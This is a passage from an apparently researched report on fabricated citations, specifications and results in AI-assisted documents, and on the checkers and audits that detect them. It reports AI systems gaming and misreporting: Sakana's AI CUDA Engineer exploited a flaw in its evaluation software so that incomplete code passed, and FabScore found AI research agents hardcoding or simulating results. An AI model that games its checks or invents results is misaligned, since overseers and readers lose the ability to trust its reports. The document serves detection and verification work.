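References are easy to look up, but false specifications can survive longer because websites copy them from one another. Thirty-nine pages in online model catalogues described a model called Qwen 3 72B, and all gave it the same license, release date and context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, never released such a model. Its April 2025 launch announcement for the Qwen 3 family listed eight models, none with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior). The name looked normal because the previous generation did include a model of that size.

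The pages may have an innocent origin. Cognitive Computations built an experimental model, *Qwen3-72B-Embiggened*, by enlarging Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter version. Its model card refers to "the full Qwen3-72B architecture", which could give the impression that Alibaba had released one. Software that collects model names for a catalogue could have mistaken the experiment for an official release, and a language model could then have filled in the missing details. No direct evidence supports either step. The pages might instead repeat a single human error.

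Whatever the cause, a reader who checked one catalogue against another would have found 38 apparent confirmations. The matching details show only that the pages probably had a common source. In this case, the developer's own announcement was better evidence than all the matching pages.

Language models have also invented details of experiments that took place. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that runs small machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers, Chris Lu and colleagues, found that one of these papers named Nvidia's V100 as the chip used in the experiments. The experiments had run on newer H100s, but the system had no access to that information. The paper also gave a version number for a software library that the system had not checked.

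The V100 was a very common research chip, and papers normally name their hardware, so this is the kind of detail a model would fill in from other papers. The models behind the AI Scientist are long out of date, but the error came from missing information, as did the fabrications that Yang and colleagues found in newer models.

In February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes low-level code for graphics chips, and claimed that its code often ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions. Outside programmers who tested the code found that some of the most impressive examples were slower or did not do the full calculation. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation software that let it avoid the check for correct answers, and withdrew the affected claims.

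Those speed-ups came from a real test, so they were not fabricated in the strict sense. The test harness was faulty and gave full marks to programs that had not done the work. Someone who checked every figure in the announcement against the test records would have found no discrepancy.

### Delve's security audits

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls, such as limits on who can access customer data. A Type II report covers how well these controls worked over several months. Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating much of the evidence.

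The accusation draws on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had identical auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. The accuser also alleges that some conclusions existed before the audit period ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence.

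The accuser, who uses the name DeepDelver and works for a former or current Delve client, gives a first-hand account of the product. DeepDelver (2026) says in *Delve* that the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and produced a public page listing security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver admits that their company knew Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable in one respect, but it also gives DeepDelver a reason to blame Delve as much as possible.

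Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditors. It also says that the allegedly false evidence consisted of standard templates for clients to use. The allegations were still unproved when IANS described the dispute at the end of March 2026.

Templates explain the sameness of the reports better than language models do. A language model writing 259 conclusions separately would probably have varied the wording, and would be very unlikely to have left out the same word each time. Copying one faulty template would repeat both the wording and the omission. A language model could have written the original template, but there is no evidence that one did. DeepDelver complains that Delve advertised AI but supplied a product "practically devoid" of it.

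Some repetition is also normal in these documents because auditors use standard language and many clients pass, so identical wording is weaker evidence of misconduct than the claim about timing. An auditor cannot know whether a control worked over six months until the six months are over. If the dates in the leaked files are genuine, ordinary use of templates would not easily explain them.

### How the faults came to light

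Outsiders exposed nearly all of these faults after the documents had passed Deloitte's review, the South African Cabinet or a public agency's editorial process. They often had no special access. They looked for a book, clicked on a link or asked a bank whether a claim about it was true. The Delve allegations depended on a leak, but there too a small detail, the same missing word, made the copying obvious.

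The exception is the AI Scientist's false claim that its experiments ran on V100 chips. An outside reader would have had no reason to doubt this and no way to check it. The developers caught the error because they knew which chips they had used.

The public cases are a poor guide to how common each fault is, because they overrepresent errors that outsiders can check, such as references to nonexistent books, and underrepresent false measurements whose records stay inside an organization. People have so far found many invented references and few invented results. That could be because models rarely invent results, or because people rarely catch them when they do.

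## Checking that a cited source exists, and what the large audits found

A reader who happened to know the field discovered the invented books in Deloitte's report. Software can now run a similar check on every reference in a document for a few cents. Researchers have used such checkers to audit millions of scientific papers, so there are much better statistics on invented references than on invented results. However, a checker shows only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. It also wrongly flags many real works, which makes the statistics harder to interpret.

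### How a reference checker works

A checker starts by finding the reference list and splitting it into entries. This is easy with the authors' source files, which usually store references in a structured form, but hard with a PDF, where line breaks and hyphens interrupt the text. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe building a checker called Hallucinator. No PDF tool they tried could extract references reliably, so they added rules for 20 reference formats.

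The checker then splits each entry into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. Mistakes here carry over into the next step. For example, if the journal name ends up in the title field, a search for that title may find nothing.

Next, the software searches bibliographic databases for the title. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields, while DBLP covers computer science and PubMed covers medicine. None is complete, so most checkers search several. Google Scholar has the widest coverage but blocks automated searches, so Hallucinator gives the user a link for searching there by hand.

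The software must then decide whether the closest title it found belongs to the same work. A common measure is

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title).

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, accepted a match if the title similarity score was 0.9 or above. For example, the title "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" has 44 characters, so a citation with one letter missing scores 1 − 1/44 = 0.98 and passes. A citation with "Video" instead of "Image" needs five changes, so it scores 0.89 and fails.

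Xu and colleagues used the same cutoff in *GhostCite*. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with about half of those generated by 13 language models in their experiment. But the cutoff is fairly crude. Twelve characters can change in a 120-character title without a flag, which is enough to replace a whole word. A reference to a real paper can also fail if someone has paraphrased the title. The software found no match for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a garbled title for a real paper by the two people cited.

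Comparing only titles also misses references that attach the wrong authors to a real title. Russinovich's documentation for *RefChecker*, a free reference checker, lists the conditions that trigger a closer look, including a work that is missing from all the databases, an identifier that leads to a different paper, and a list of three or more authors of whom fewer than 60% match. A year that is off by one does not trigger a closer look.

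A language model with web search then looks for each suspicious reference. It has to find a page for the work itself, not just a mention in another paper's reference list. If it finds one, RefChecker compares the title, authors and year again.

That last comparison is important because language models have been poor judges of references on their own. When Xu and colleagues asked the same 13 models, with search switched on, whether each of 100 references was valid, the models averaged 38% correct. Half the references were valid, so random guessing would have averaged 50%. The later GPT-5.2 still flagged nearly half of all real citations, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

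A person then checks any reference still in doubt. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how the news team at the journal *Nature* tried the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked through the archives of the journal that had supposedly published the work. Manual checking is slow. Xu's team needed 16 people for about a month to check 2,530 flagged references.

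### Why most flags can be wrong

Because invented references are rare, even an accurate checker can flag more real references than invented ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 references, 50 (0.5%) are invented. A checker that catches 95% of the invented references and wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,950 real ones would flag about 48 invented references and 149 real ones.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
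- False flags: 0.015 × 9,950 ≈ 149
- Share of flags that are correct: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 149) ≈ 24%

A second check, such as a web search, could clear most of the false flags and leave only 0.1% of the real references flagged, or about 10. The share of correct flags would then rise to 47.5 ÷ 57.5, or about 83%, assuming the second check never clears an invented reference. That share would fall to about 32% if invented references made up only 0.05% of the list.

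If errors are independent, an author who cites 40 real works has a 45% chance of at least one false flag from the first check alone, but only a 4% chance after both. A conference that penalized authors without running the second check would accuse many innocent people.

Real audits have produced similar shares of false flags. Of the 2,530 references that Xu's software flagged, people confirmed 739 (29.2%) as invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of these, and the other 136 were real works with wrong details. Another 1,301 flagged references were valid, and the remaining 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a bad reference in only 295 of the 2,950 papers that their software flagged.

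Their data also show that several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of a bad reference than a single flag. Of the papers with one flag, 5% had a bad reference, compared with 41% of papers with three flags and all ten papers with nine or more.

A high accuracy score on a benchmark can therefore be misleading. The Decoder reports that the checker that comes with *CiteAudit*, which divides the work among five AI agents, is 97.2% accurate. If the checker made mistakes equally often on real and invented references, only about 15% of its flags would be correct in the illustration above.

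In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free citation checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
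| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

These false-flag rates are very high, but the test was small. Its problem references also included ordinary mistakes such as a wrong DOI, so it doesn't show how often the checkers would call a real paper invented. Stringhini and Blackburn had better results when they ran Hallucinator on 50 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and 107 of those flags were correct. It wrongly flagged the other 65, about 2.6% of the real references. However, they had chosen papers already known to contain invented references, which raises the share of correct flags.

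In one audit, extraction errors produced the main finding. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier claim that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. The original software worked from PDFs, where the space after a DOI sometimes disappeared, so it looked up the DOI with the next words attached. It also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

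İlter used the papers' source files instead and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the original software had classified as "phantoms".

### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total without judging each reference. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested how instructions affect citations.) They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dating mainly from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that are often not yet peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

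A title search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% of the references unmatched. Many of these pointed to non-academic sources. The team used the language model GPT-4o-mini to identify and remove those, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search lowered it to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

About 1.7 million references, or 1.54% of the 111 million, are too many to check by hand. The search also finds no match for some references in papers written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people could have used a language model to write them. Zhao and colleagues treat the unmatched share in those earlier years as their method's error rate and count only the excess. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage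 points to language models, without identifying which references were invented.

This is a good way to deal with false flags, because obscure journals and badly extracted titles affect both periods. But it works only if those ordinary failures stay equally common. If authors now cite more blog posts and company reports, or more papers that are too new to be in the databases, the extra false flags would look like hallucinations.

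But it probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references. The same is true of whole subfields (correlation 0.44), though that is weaker evidence because a field that uses AI heavily may also cite more unusual sources.

| Archive | Share of references estimated to be invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
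|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these archives for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The data support much less precision than that, partly because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a 10% sample of papers. The estimate also leaves out real titles cited with invented authors, because they counted only titles that do not exist.

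The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest this reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which add citations automatically. If so, connecting models to search did not prevent the problem and may have spread it, because more people let the software choose their sources.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few references from a chatbot without checking them, and that entirely faked papers are a small part of the problem. Authors working alone or in small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large teams.

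İlter found 11 of the 13 invented references in two papers, but even the worse of these had 7 among 336 references, or about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues would also have classed it as lightly affected. A reader who checked ten of its references at random would probably not find an invented one.

Existing checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that invented references were several times as common in them as in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists.

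They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers and editors therefore rarely remove false references from papers they go on to publish. The 85.3% figure excludes rejected papers, and rejection may keep many more false references from being published. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference checks to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers.

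### Why other audits give different rates

Several other audits report the share of papers affected instead of the share of references. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University published one on biomedical research in *The Lancet* in May 2026. For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem ran RefChecker on papers from four computer science conferences; one of the scans cost about $0.04 a paper. GPTZero examined papers from NeurIPS 2025.

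| Audit | Papers | What counted as a bad reference | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 2.5 million biomedical papers | Identifier leads to a different work, and no database has the title | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 (with two or more) |
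| GPTZero | 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | Software flags it and a person agrees | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers at three language-processing conferences | No such work, or at least two wrong details | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences | Title is untraceable or wrong | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |

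The share of papers containing an invented reference can be much higher than the share of references that are invented. If 0.4% of references were invented and spread at random among papers, about 15% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. The real share is lower because invented references cluster to some extent in the same papers.

This does not explain the largest disagreement. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that Topaz's team found 4,046 fake citations in just over three years of PubMed Central papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many in the same archive for a single month.

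The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. It could not count an invented reference that had neither, however obvious the invention was. According to Badalova and Mayr, the team verified 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references. Practical Neurology notes that the team also estimated how many of its findings were correct, but not how many fakes it missed.

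The *Lancet* total is therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is meant to be complete, but it could also include changes unrelated to AI. The two audits agree much more closely on the trend. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the *Lancet* rates as one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

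The two audits of NeurIPS 2025 papers also got different results. GPTZero listed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated citations in about one paper in twenty, which would be more than 200 papers.

Part of the gap exists because GPTZero missed some invented references. Hallucinator found 36 more in 50 of the papers on GPTZero's list, so there were probably others in papers that GPTZero had cleared. RefChecker may also count some real works as invented, because it relies on a language model's web search for difficult cases, whereas GPTZero had people confirm each case. The share of NeurIPS papers with an invented reference is probably above 1%, but the estimate of one in twenty is less certain.

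Russinovich and colleagues count a real paper with a largely wrong author list as hallucinated, but this report calls that a corrupted reference. GPTZero's list also mixes different kinds of error. Samar Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies 66 of the list's 100 citations as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four, the main fault was a valid identifier that belonged to a different paper, and another 29 had this as a secondary fault, so a working link is poor evidence that a reference is correct. Two still contained placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", which several expert reviewers had apparently missed.

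Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the main language-processing conferences, so they would have missed an invented article in a medical journal. Xu and colleagues checked references of every kind, but their count includes paraphrased titles of real papers, a mistake people made long before ChatGPT. This may be one reason their rate rose less sharply. *Testing Our Foundations* used a stricter definition and found invented references in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 computing education conference.

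Naddaf and Quill wanted an estimate for all fields. Grounded AI's software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed not to exist. Another 22 had been flagged in error, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The journalists did not check the rest of the sample, some of which the software had also flagged, so the true rate in the sample was probably higher.

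Most of these audits carefully checked the references they flagged but did much less to find what they had missed. Xu and colleagues found nothing wrong in a random sample of 400 references that their software had accepted, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Among 2.2 million references, that rate would mean more than 16,000 errors, compared with the 739 they found.

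GPTZero also screens papers before acceptance. It checked more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference and flagged 9,000 for human review, according to Naddaf and Quill. The flagged citations appeared in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organizers rejected manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many there were.

### Missing sources and invented entries

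Databases cover journal articles and conference papers much better than other documents. Of the 326 references that needed a human decision in İlter's second audit, 79 were sources such as blog posts, model cards, technical reports and theses. Hallucinator wrongly flagged citations of the GPT-4 and DeepSeek reports six times because of confusion over whether the author was the company or a list of people. AI safety documents often cite such sources, so a checker would probably produce more false flags on a system card than on an ordinary paper.

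Some invented references go undetected because they closely resemble real ones. Nine of the 13 that İlter found combined parts of real publications. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with the correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a paper with almost the right name. Comparing authors exposed only two of the nine. In five cases, the software couldn't find the real paper from the altered title, so it had no authors to compare.

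Databases can also pick up invented works from the papers that cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Stringhini and Blackburn came across similar entries while screening conference submissions, and the papers citing them were AI-generated.

An invented reference can spread from paper to paper. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS citations to an early version of another paper, which cited the same nonexistent work. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it there, but an author could also have copied it. Garbled references to real papers already spread this way. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited an image recognition paper under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations under that title.

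This makes it risky to accept a work as real because others have cited it. Zhao and colleagues did so when several papers cited the same title, so their method will miss more invented works as citations to them spread. RefChecker requires a page for the work itself, which is safer but will reject some real works that are not online. Xu's team found a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that the same group of researchers had cited repeatedly. Google Scholar had an entry for it, but the volume and page numbers didn't match the journal's records, and the article was not in the journal's archive.

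## Checking that a source supports a claim and that a number was measured

A reference checker would have passed KPMG's citation about UBS, because the page existed and the title was right. But the page didn't describe the AI agents that KPMG said the bank was using, and someone had to read it and compare it with KPMG's sentence to find that out. This takes much longer than looking up a title, especially if the cited work is a 40-page paper, and careful readers can disagree about whether a passage supports the claim. Numbers are even harder to check, because no public database lists the results of a company's internal tests. A reader who doubts a number needs the code or the test records.

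### Comparing a claim with its source

Authors misrepresented their sources long before chatbots existed. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of medical journals, which estimated that 25.4% of citations misrepresented the source in some way and that 11.9% contained a major error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give the example of a study that found the number of focus groups in published research ranged from 1 to 96. Another paper wrongly cited that study as recommending a particular number. The researchers later examined 205 articles that cited their study and found this kind of mistake in about half.

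Software usually checks a citation in three steps. It identifies the claim the source is cited for, finds the relevant passage in the source, and assesses whether that passage supports the claim.

Identifying the claim that a source should support can be difficult because a citation may apply to only part of a sentence. Suppose a paper says that social networks help people keep in touch with old friends, cites a study, and adds that this is why few users close their accounts. The study needs to support only the part about old friends, so software that tests the whole sentence may flag an accurate citation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, had GPT-5-mini cut each sentence down to the part that the source should support. The model then rewrote that part to begin with "The study" and joined separate assertions with "and", so that the next steps would cover all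 of them.

The team tested this on real citations that three experts had labeled. Conventional search software using the original sentence found 38% of the relevant passages, while a language model searching with the rewritten claim found 64%. The team then had 18 models judge whether each of 144 citations was accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. On a scale where 1 means every verdict is right, the models' best automated scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.69, at about one cent per citation. Better search would not eliminate the errors, since GPT-5-mini scored only 0.75 even when experts supplied both the claim and the evidence.

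Newer models do well when they are given the right passage. Liu's team tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citing sentences, each paired with a passage. The models judged 95% to 98% of the citations correctly. However, in nearly half of the wrong citations, the passage contained no relevant statement, which is the easiest fault to spot. The models were much worse at identifying subtler faults, such as a source that supports only part of the claim. They also tended to correct a wrong name in their reasoning before judging the citation, which hid the error. That would be a problem when checking a system card, where one wrong model name can reverse a comparison.

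Models that check claims against sources make more mistakes on harder material. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) edited a report so that most of its claims no longer matched the linked sources. For example, one claim described the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum, while the linked textbook defined it as infinite. Eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 at picking out the supported claims (1 is perfect), and the differences were too small to rank them.

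The team used six models to help label the claims. On claims where the models disagreed, none matched the human reviewer more than 67% of the time.

*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that matches the best published ones on a standard benchmark, with a balanced accuracy of 79.5% (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims). A judging model's error rate can range from about 2% to more than 20%, depending on how subtle the errors are and whether the model has the right passage.

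A model checking whether a source supports a claim needs access to the source. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that models without the citation data rated how well-referenced a text looked, and their ratings did not agree with one another.

### BibAgent and FACTUM

*BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses its most expensive model only for difficult citations. If the full text of the source is available, the system works as follows.

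1. It finds the ten paragraphs closest in meaning to the claim and narrows them to the best three.
2. A small model estimates the probability that a few consecutive sentences from those paragraphs imply or contradict the claim. If one of these probabilities is above 90%, BibAgent accepts that answer.
3. Otherwise, a large reasoning model answers several times and the majority wins. If fewer than 60% of the answers agree, BibAgent calls the citation undecidable and shows the passages to a person.

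BibAgent scored 80% to 100%, depending on the underlying model. The same models scored 55% to 97% when they just read the whole source. These figures overstate how well the systems do on a single attempt, because each system had three attempts at every citation and succeeded if any of them was right. A system with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.3³ = 97%. All 6,350 test citations were deliberate errors written by a language model and checked by experts, so the results don't show how often BibAgent would flag a correct citation.

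When a source is behind a paywall, BibAgent checks the citation against other papers' descriptions of the source. It gives more weight to influential papers and returns no answer if it finds fewer than six. This method scored 54% to 80%, but it only tests whether a citation agrees with other citations. About half of the articles that cited the focus-group study described it incorrectly, so BibAgent might well approve the same error in another paper.

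FACTUM looks for signs of a bad citation inside the model that writes the text. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, recorded the internal activity of two small Llama models at the moment they produced each citation. They took four measurements:

- how closely the citation matched the source text that the model was attending to
- how much attention went to the very first token, which seems to help models combine information
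- how strongly the model's stored knowledge affected the output
- whether that knowledge pushed the output in the same direction as the source text

A simple statistical classifier then used the measurements to flag citations that might be unsupported. For the larger Llama model, the best version caught 69% of unsupported citations, but only 33% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would have been correct about 19% of the time, because that share of the model's citations was unsupported. FACTUM also needs access to the model's internals, so a reader who has only the finished report cannot use it.

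Dassen and colleagues planted a false citation in their own paper to show how easily readers accept one. They cited Shakespeare's sonnets in support of the claim that citations increase trust, and admitted it at the end.

### Tracing numbers with FabScore

The best evidence that a number was measured is the code that produced it and the records the code left. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a four-stage system that uses both to check papers written by AI.

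1. **Extraction.** A coding agent, an AI system that can read files and run programs, lists the numerical results and figures in the paper. Each one becomes a claim to check.
2. **Static analysis.** The agent reads the code, data and logs without running anything and looks for contradictions with the paper.
3. **Execution.** If reading cannot settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment.
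4. **Verdict.** The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts. If several kinds of fabrication apply, it chooses the one that comes earliest in the experiment.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 papers.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or records support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's description | 1.4% |
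| Experiment fabrication | The code does not carry out the procedure in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number differs from the logs or from a new run | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds nothing relevant to the claim | 28.8% (with the next row) |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds something relevant but not enough to decide | |

FabScore judged 21.2% of all the claims to be fabricated. Its definition of fabrication is broad and includes figures that the AI miscopied and bugs that make the code depart from the paper's description. In 86% of the fabricated results, the reported number contradicted records that the AI already had. For example, one paper claimed a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file gave 2.2.

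In other cases, the number was clearly invented. One paper reported an 85.5% success rate for its method, but the script had added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Hardcoded or simulated values like this accounted for 45% of the experiment fabrications.

The rates varied greatly between sources. The sources in the next table are three fully automated research systems and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author and some human involvement.

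| Source | Claims judged fabricated | Claims FabScore could not verify or refute | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

FabScore labelled 11.7% of the claims in accepted conference papers as fabricated, but it could settle only 31.5% of the claims. Of those it settled, it labelled 37% as fabricated (11.7 ÷ 31.5). FARS did much better, with 97.9% of its claims verified. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because FARS used more advanced models and divided the work among several agents.

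Six AI researchers examined FabScore's 144 flags in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of them. They agreed with the type of fabrication FabScore had assigned in 119 of those 142 cases. A flag from FabScore is therefore strong evidence of fabrication, but nobody searched the papers for fabrications it missed.

The version that used Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent produced the 142 confirmed flags, and it probably missed many fabrications. A version that used OpenAI's Codex raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its flags in the same 30 papers. If the two versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude version found at most 53% of the fabrications. Chen and colleagues used the Claude version for their main results, so the true rate may be well above 21.2%.

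Reading a paper without its code is a poor way to check its claims. AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 14% of the fabrications that FabScore found there, and most of the reviews that caught one did so because the paper contradicted itself. A false paper may contain no such contradiction. *ScientistOne* (2026), for example, describes an AI-written paper about a scheduling system called STAR that claimed three technical innovations, none of which were in the code.

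A number can also be real but reported for the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) calls such figures misattributed. For example, a table might list one model's 98% refusal rate under another model's name. Someone who searched the logs for "98%" would find it and approve the table. The auditing model in *RECLAIM* (2026) guards against this by tracing each number to the run that produced it and checking that the run used the right settings.

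Checks that need less computation can catch some of the cruder fabrications. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes software that scans code for warning signs, such as results typed directly into the program or random data that replaces a missing file. The software doesn't run the code or call a language model.

An outsider who ran FabScore on a system card would mostly get the verdict "no code files", because developers keep private much of the code and most of the logs from their safety tests. The developer could run such a check before publishing the card.

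### Arithmetic checks

A reader can catch some wrong numbers with a calculator. Suppose a developer reports a score of 83.3% on a 50-item test. If the model took the test once and each answer was either right or wrong, that score is impossible, because 41 correct answers give 82% and 42 give 84%.

A reported score of 83.3% on a 50-item test could still be a real measurement, even though no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives that percentage. The developer may have run the test three times and counted 125 correct answers out of 150, or dropped two faulty items and counted 40 out of 48. Both give 83.3%. The document may have left out this detail, so the reader can ask the developer how many runs and items the score covers.

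The check can't be done if the developer withholds the number of items. A score of 83.3% could mean 5 out of 6, 25 out of 30 or 50 out of 60. Many publications leave this number out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that of 60 papers that reported an improvement in scores from a language model judge, only 39 gave the number of items.

The check also gets weaker as the test gets larger. There are 1,001 possible scores with one decimal place from 0.0% to 100.0%, but a single run of a 50-item test can produce only 51 of them, so a score picked at random would pass about 5% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate of 84.3% passes the check, but with 610 attempts, 61% of random scores would pass too. With 1,000 or more attempts, every score with one decimal place is possible.

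A reader can check related scores against each other. Suppose a developer tests a safety filter on 40 harmful and 60 harmless requests. The filter blocks 90% of the harmful ones (36) and allows 95% of the harmless ones (57), so its overall accuracy must be 93%. If the document gives 96%, it contains an error. The reader could spot this error even without knowing the number of requests, because the overall accuracy has to lie between 90% and 95%.

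*mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software that automates such comparisons for 20 common scores. The method is numerical and doesn't rely on statistical guesswork. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains that a contradiction means either the scores or the assumed setup must be wrong.

Psychologists were using similar checks years before ChatGPT. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study that used a program called statcheck to recalculate about 250,000 statistical results. About half of the papers they came from contained at least one inconsistency. An arithmetic error is therefore poor evidence that a language model wrote the text.

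### Detecting AI-written text

Some AI-text detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since these models tend to choose likely words. The accuracy of both methods depends on the text. Technical prose is often predictable even when a person writes it, and human editing can remove the patterns that a detector relies on. An error rate measured on unedited student essays is therefore a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on a system card that a newer model drafted and several people revised.

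Researchers can also estimate how common AI writing is across a whole literature by comparing how often words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", appear before and after ChatGPT's release. If 1% of abstracts contained one of these words in 2022 and 8% do now, AI probably helped to write at least 7% of abstracts. The true share could be higher, because many AI-written abstracts contain none of the words, or lower, because people pick up fashionable words from one another. Researchers cannot tell from this estimate which abstracts AI helped to write.

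*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a tool that looks for invented results rather than AI-written prose. It uses a language model to compare how predictable a table's text is with how predictable its numbers are. The paper recommends the tool only for choosing which papers a person should examine, and warns against treating its output as evidence of misconduct.

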